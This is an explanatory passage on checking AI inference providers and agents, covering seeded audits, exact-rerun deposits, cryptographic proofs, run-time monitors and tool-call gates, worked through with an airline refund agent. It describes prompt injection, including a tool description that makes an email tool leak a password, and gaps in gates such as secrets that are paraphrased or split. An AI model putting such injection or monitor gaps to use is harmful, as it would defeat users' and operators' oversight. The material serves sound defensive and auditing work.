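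Providers sometimes run something other than what they advertise. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention tests of companies serving the open model Kimi K2. On a rough measure of how the model called tools, some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61% to 72% of the time. They also cite a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

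The method relies on a sampling technique that many servers use, in which the server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as the usual formula. Suppose "approve" scores 2.0 and "refuse" 1.6 at temperature 1, and the seed produces the random numbers −0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 1.9 and 2.5, so the model writes "refuse". An auditor with the same seed gets nearly the same totals. If the provider had reported "approve", its total would be 0.6 below that of the auditor's choice, far more than rounding would normally explain. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with runs known to be honest.

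Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models. With the seed fixed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. On the two smaller models, the method reliably detected a wrong seed, or weights cut to four bits, within 100 to 500 tokens. A subtler change, storing intermediate results in fewer bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. They used only thresholds at which an honest provider would be wrongly flagged at most 1% of the time. On the third model, when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs, the standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, but it could when the auditor's equipment matched the provider's.

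The seed makes the check much harder to fool. A simpler test without a seed measures only how probable the provider's tokens are on average. A provider running a degraded model could pass that test by adjusting the temperature until the average looked right, but the seeded test still detected this.

Still, the method is better at finding a provider's general faults than at settling one dispute. With a minor fault, over 95% of tokens are often unchanged, so a refusal that a customer received might be identical under the declared model and the faulty one. The auditor also needs the model's weights and the seed, so customers of closed models can't do the audit.

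#### Exact matches and deposits

In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a service designed to make the match exact. A customer's request specifies the software, the type of GPU and the seed. The company running the model signs a receipt and publishes an encrypted record. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the answer. If someone does, a committee reruns the request on secure hardware, and the company loses a deposit unless at least two-thirds of the votes confirm the answer.

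In their tests, all 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs gave identical results, but no results matched between an H100 and an older A100. They compared the model's scores as well as its text, so a difference too small to change a word still counted as a mismatch. They also had to switch on error correction in the GPUs' memory, because faulty memory had made some results vary.

The deposit makes cheating unprofitable even if few people check. Suppose a company gains €1 by cheating on an answer and loses €99 if someone catches it. Cheating loses money on average once outsiders challenge more than 1% of answers. But a customer who complains after the challenge period can't claim against the deposit. And a successful check shows only that the declared model produced the refusal, which may still have been a mistake.

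#### Approximate matches

Many hosted models can't reproduce an earlier output exactly when rerun. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes accepting a rerun if it is similar enough to the original. In a study of nine models from seven providers, the average similarity between repeated outputs ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5, on a scale where 1 means identical.

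If an agent passes n such checks on randomly chosen prompts, Zhou uses the same formula as for a test record with no failures to bound the share of prompts on which it would fail. At 99% confidence, that share is at most about 9% after 50 checks and less than 1% after 500.

These bounds mean little if the check is easy to pass. For prose, Zhou sets the required similarity at 0.10, but outputs from different providers' models had an average similarity of 0.114, so a provider could substitute another model and often pass. Zhou suggests combining four measures of similarity to make the check stricter.

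Zhou also proves that one uncheckable agent undermines the checks on every agent after it. Suppose one agent summarises the customer's letter and another uses the summary to decide her claim. Rerunning the second agent can show that the refusal followed from the summary. But if nobody can check the first agent, the summary may not have come from the declared model.

#### Proofs that keep the model secret

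Researchers are trying to let providers of closed models prove what they ran without revealing it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), for example, has the provider seal a record of its computation before it learns which parts it must prove. *IMMACULATE* (2026) also relies on random audits. The provider publishes a hash of its model and records the scores behind each choice, but it may delete the records after a set time if the user hasn't asked for an audit.

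*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) goes further by including the sampling key in the provider's commitment. The model runs normally, and a separate program later proves randomly selected parts of the calculation. By default, the system aims to catch a provider when at least half of the computation is wrong. Each random check would then have at most a one-half chance of missing the problem, so the chance that 105 checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song uses that many because a cheating provider could keep trying, and even after 2⁶⁴ attempts its chance of success would be less than 2⁻⁴⁰.

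Even in a lighter mode with fewer checks, one proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The default settings also allow almost half the tokens in a response to be substituted. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

Even the stricter setting might not protect the refused customer, because changing "approve" to "refuse" takes only one token. Song's system defends against providers that save money by running a cheaper model. It doesn't stop a provider from trying different values for its own random contribution until it gets the answer it wants, which is the same key-shopping problem. An operator that needs to prove a single random choice should leave that choice to ordinary software.

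### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Aviation engineers use a method called run-time assurance for software they can't fully verify. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published a standard practice for the method, F3269, which covered drones with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. It extended the practice to other aircraft in 2021.

A complex function, such as a neural network for steering, flies the aircraft in normal conditions. A simpler program monitors the flight and, if the aircraft gets too close to a limit, hands control to a backup whose behaviour engineers understand well. The monitor and the backup need strong evidence of safety, but the neural network needs less because the aircraft doesn't depend on it to stay within the limits.

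The monitor has to switch to the backup before the agent reaches the limit. Suppose a drone that must stay below 120 metres is climbing at 5 metres a second, and the backup needs three seconds to slow the climb steadily to zero. The drone will rise another 7.5 metres after the backup takes over, so the monitor must switch by 112.5 metres. Engineers can calculate that height only if they know how the backup will behave.

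The same approach can guard against human mistakes. Many American F-16 fighters have a system that predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If the pilot doesn't react in time, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

An AI agent can have a similar monitor, usually a gate that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break a fixed rule, much as trading firms block orders outside preset limits. Finding a safe backup is harder. Blocking a suspicious payment does little immediate harm. But a customer whose refund is blocked is no better off than if the agent had refused it, so the airline needs staff to take over blocked claims.

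### Checking each tool call

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, built a gate against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page, document or tool description. They argue that vetting a tool before installing it isn't enough. For example, a tool's code might send whatever email the model writes. A harmless version comes with written instructions to use a fixed template, and a malicious version comes with instructions to include a password. Both versions have the same code, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart.

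PACE therefore checks each tool call just before it runs. It first freezes the call so the agent can't change it during the check. Then it traces where each argument came from and lists what the call would do, such as which file it would change. It compares those effects with permissions derived only from the user's authenticated request, so text that the model reads or writes can't grant new permissions. PACE also records what each decision was based on, so someone can recheck the decision without rerunning the agent.

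Li and colleagues compared PACE with other defences on eight sets of tests, using three families of models. PACE did best in 62 of 79 comparisons of how often attacks succeeded, and tied for best in another 14. It reduced the agents' scores on ordinary tasks by at most three points. The check on a call's effects accounted for most of the improvement in security.

They also ran a small search for attacks adapted to the defence, and none of 30 attempts succeeded. Even if those attempts had been a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

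The version they tested is looser than the one their proofs cover. It can restore a call that one of its checks has blocked, or repair a call without rechecking its final form. The proofs also cover only the flows of information and effects represented in the system's tool descriptions. The system's search for leaked secrets recognises several encodings but can miss a secret that the model paraphrases, translates or splits into pieces.

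PACE treats the user's request as the source of authority, which makes sense for an assistant that works for its user. But the refund agent's user is the customer, who might be trying to cheat. To use PACE for this agent, the airline would have to derive the permissions from the order record and the fare rules instead.

### Checking the result of a whole task

Mandl and colleagues propose a "controlled variation space", in which the agent can take any path without being checked at every step, but its work remains provisional until the result passes a fixed check. The operator sets the conditions before the run, and the agent can't change them. Anything irreversible, such as a payment, needs a check before it happens.

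Their example is a coding agent that must make a payment program reject invalid bank account numbers. The result has to pass the existing tests, use only approved outside software, and change files in only one folder. One run writes its own validation code and passes. Another uses an unapproved library, so the gate rejects its work even though the code may work correctly. A third passes with code quite different from the first. The operator accepts either passing version and doesn't need the agent to write the same code twice.

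These checks can miss cases that nobody thought of. If the tests don't cover account numbers in lower-case letters, one version of the program might accept them and another reject them, and both would pass. Similarly, if the airline's conditions don't state whether a child's illness justifies a refund, the refund agent could approve such a claim in one run and refuse it in another without breaking any rule.

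Mandl and colleagues report no measurements of the design they propose, but they summarise Dhage's experiments on agents doing regulated tasks. Restricting the order of the agents' steps, forcing them to use certain tools and checking their output had mixed effects on whether repeated runs agreed. Adding a check of the agent's plan before it used any tools made most set-ups fully reproducible, although the effect on speed depended on the model. Checking an agent's plan before it acts can therefore reduce variation as well as limit its consequences.

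### Permitted actions that are still wrong

A gate checks whether the rules allow an action, but not whether the action suits the case. Suppose a customer's certificate covers 3 May but her flight left on 3 June, and the agent misreads the date and pays her €400. The amount is below the limit, the order exists and the money goes to the right card, so the gate lets the payment through.

More rules can catch some of these mistakes. For example, the airline could use ordinary software to compare the dates once someone has entered them in a form. But if the agent fills in the form and misreads the certificate, the software may compare the wrong dates. Mandl and colleagues advise using such a design mainly where a result is much easier to check than to produce. Code with good tests often meets that condition, but a decision about whether a letter describes an illness serious enough to prevent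 travel usually doesn't, because checking it requires human judgement.

A gate also can't correct an agent that fails to act. If the agent never opens a claim, the gate has no proposed action to check, so the airline would need a separate alarm for claims that have waited too long.

### Both designs in the refund agent

Suppose the airline checks 35% of medical certificates. On the earlier figures, a forger gains €300 if nobody checks and loses €700 if someone does, so she would lose €50 on average. Before each month begins, the airline publishes a commitment to that month's key and to the 35% rule, then adds the next value from a public source of random numbers. Ordinary software draws a number for each ticket, and the airline checks the certificate if the number is below 0.35. A customer who suspects an employee singled her out can later have an auditor confirm that her number was, say,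 0.21.

The model reads the customer's letter, looks up the order and proposes a decision. Its wording and the order of its steps can vary. Before any payment, a gate checks that the order exists, that total refunds don't exceed the price paid, and that the money goes back to the original card. It sends any payment that fails these checks to staff. The gate also requires each refusal to cite a fare rule that applies to that type of ticket. This would stop the agent from inventing a rule, but not from misunderstanding the letter.

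To find wrongful refusals, the airline can use a second draw to select 5% of all refusals for staff to review. If the agent refuses 10,000 claims in a month, staff review about 500. If they find no mistakes, the airline can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the refusals were wrong. If they find 25, it should expect about 500 wrongful refusals in total, and it should reopen the claims nobody has reviewed, since most of the mistakes will be there. Because the draw can be checked, the airline can't improve its record by choosing easy cases for review.

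The second draw needs its own number, which the software can produce by adding the word "review" to the inputs. If the airline reused the first number and reviewed refusals below 0.05, staff would already have checked the certificate for every medical claim in the review. Staff are most likely to have caught mistakes in those claims, so the review would make the agent look more accurate than it is.
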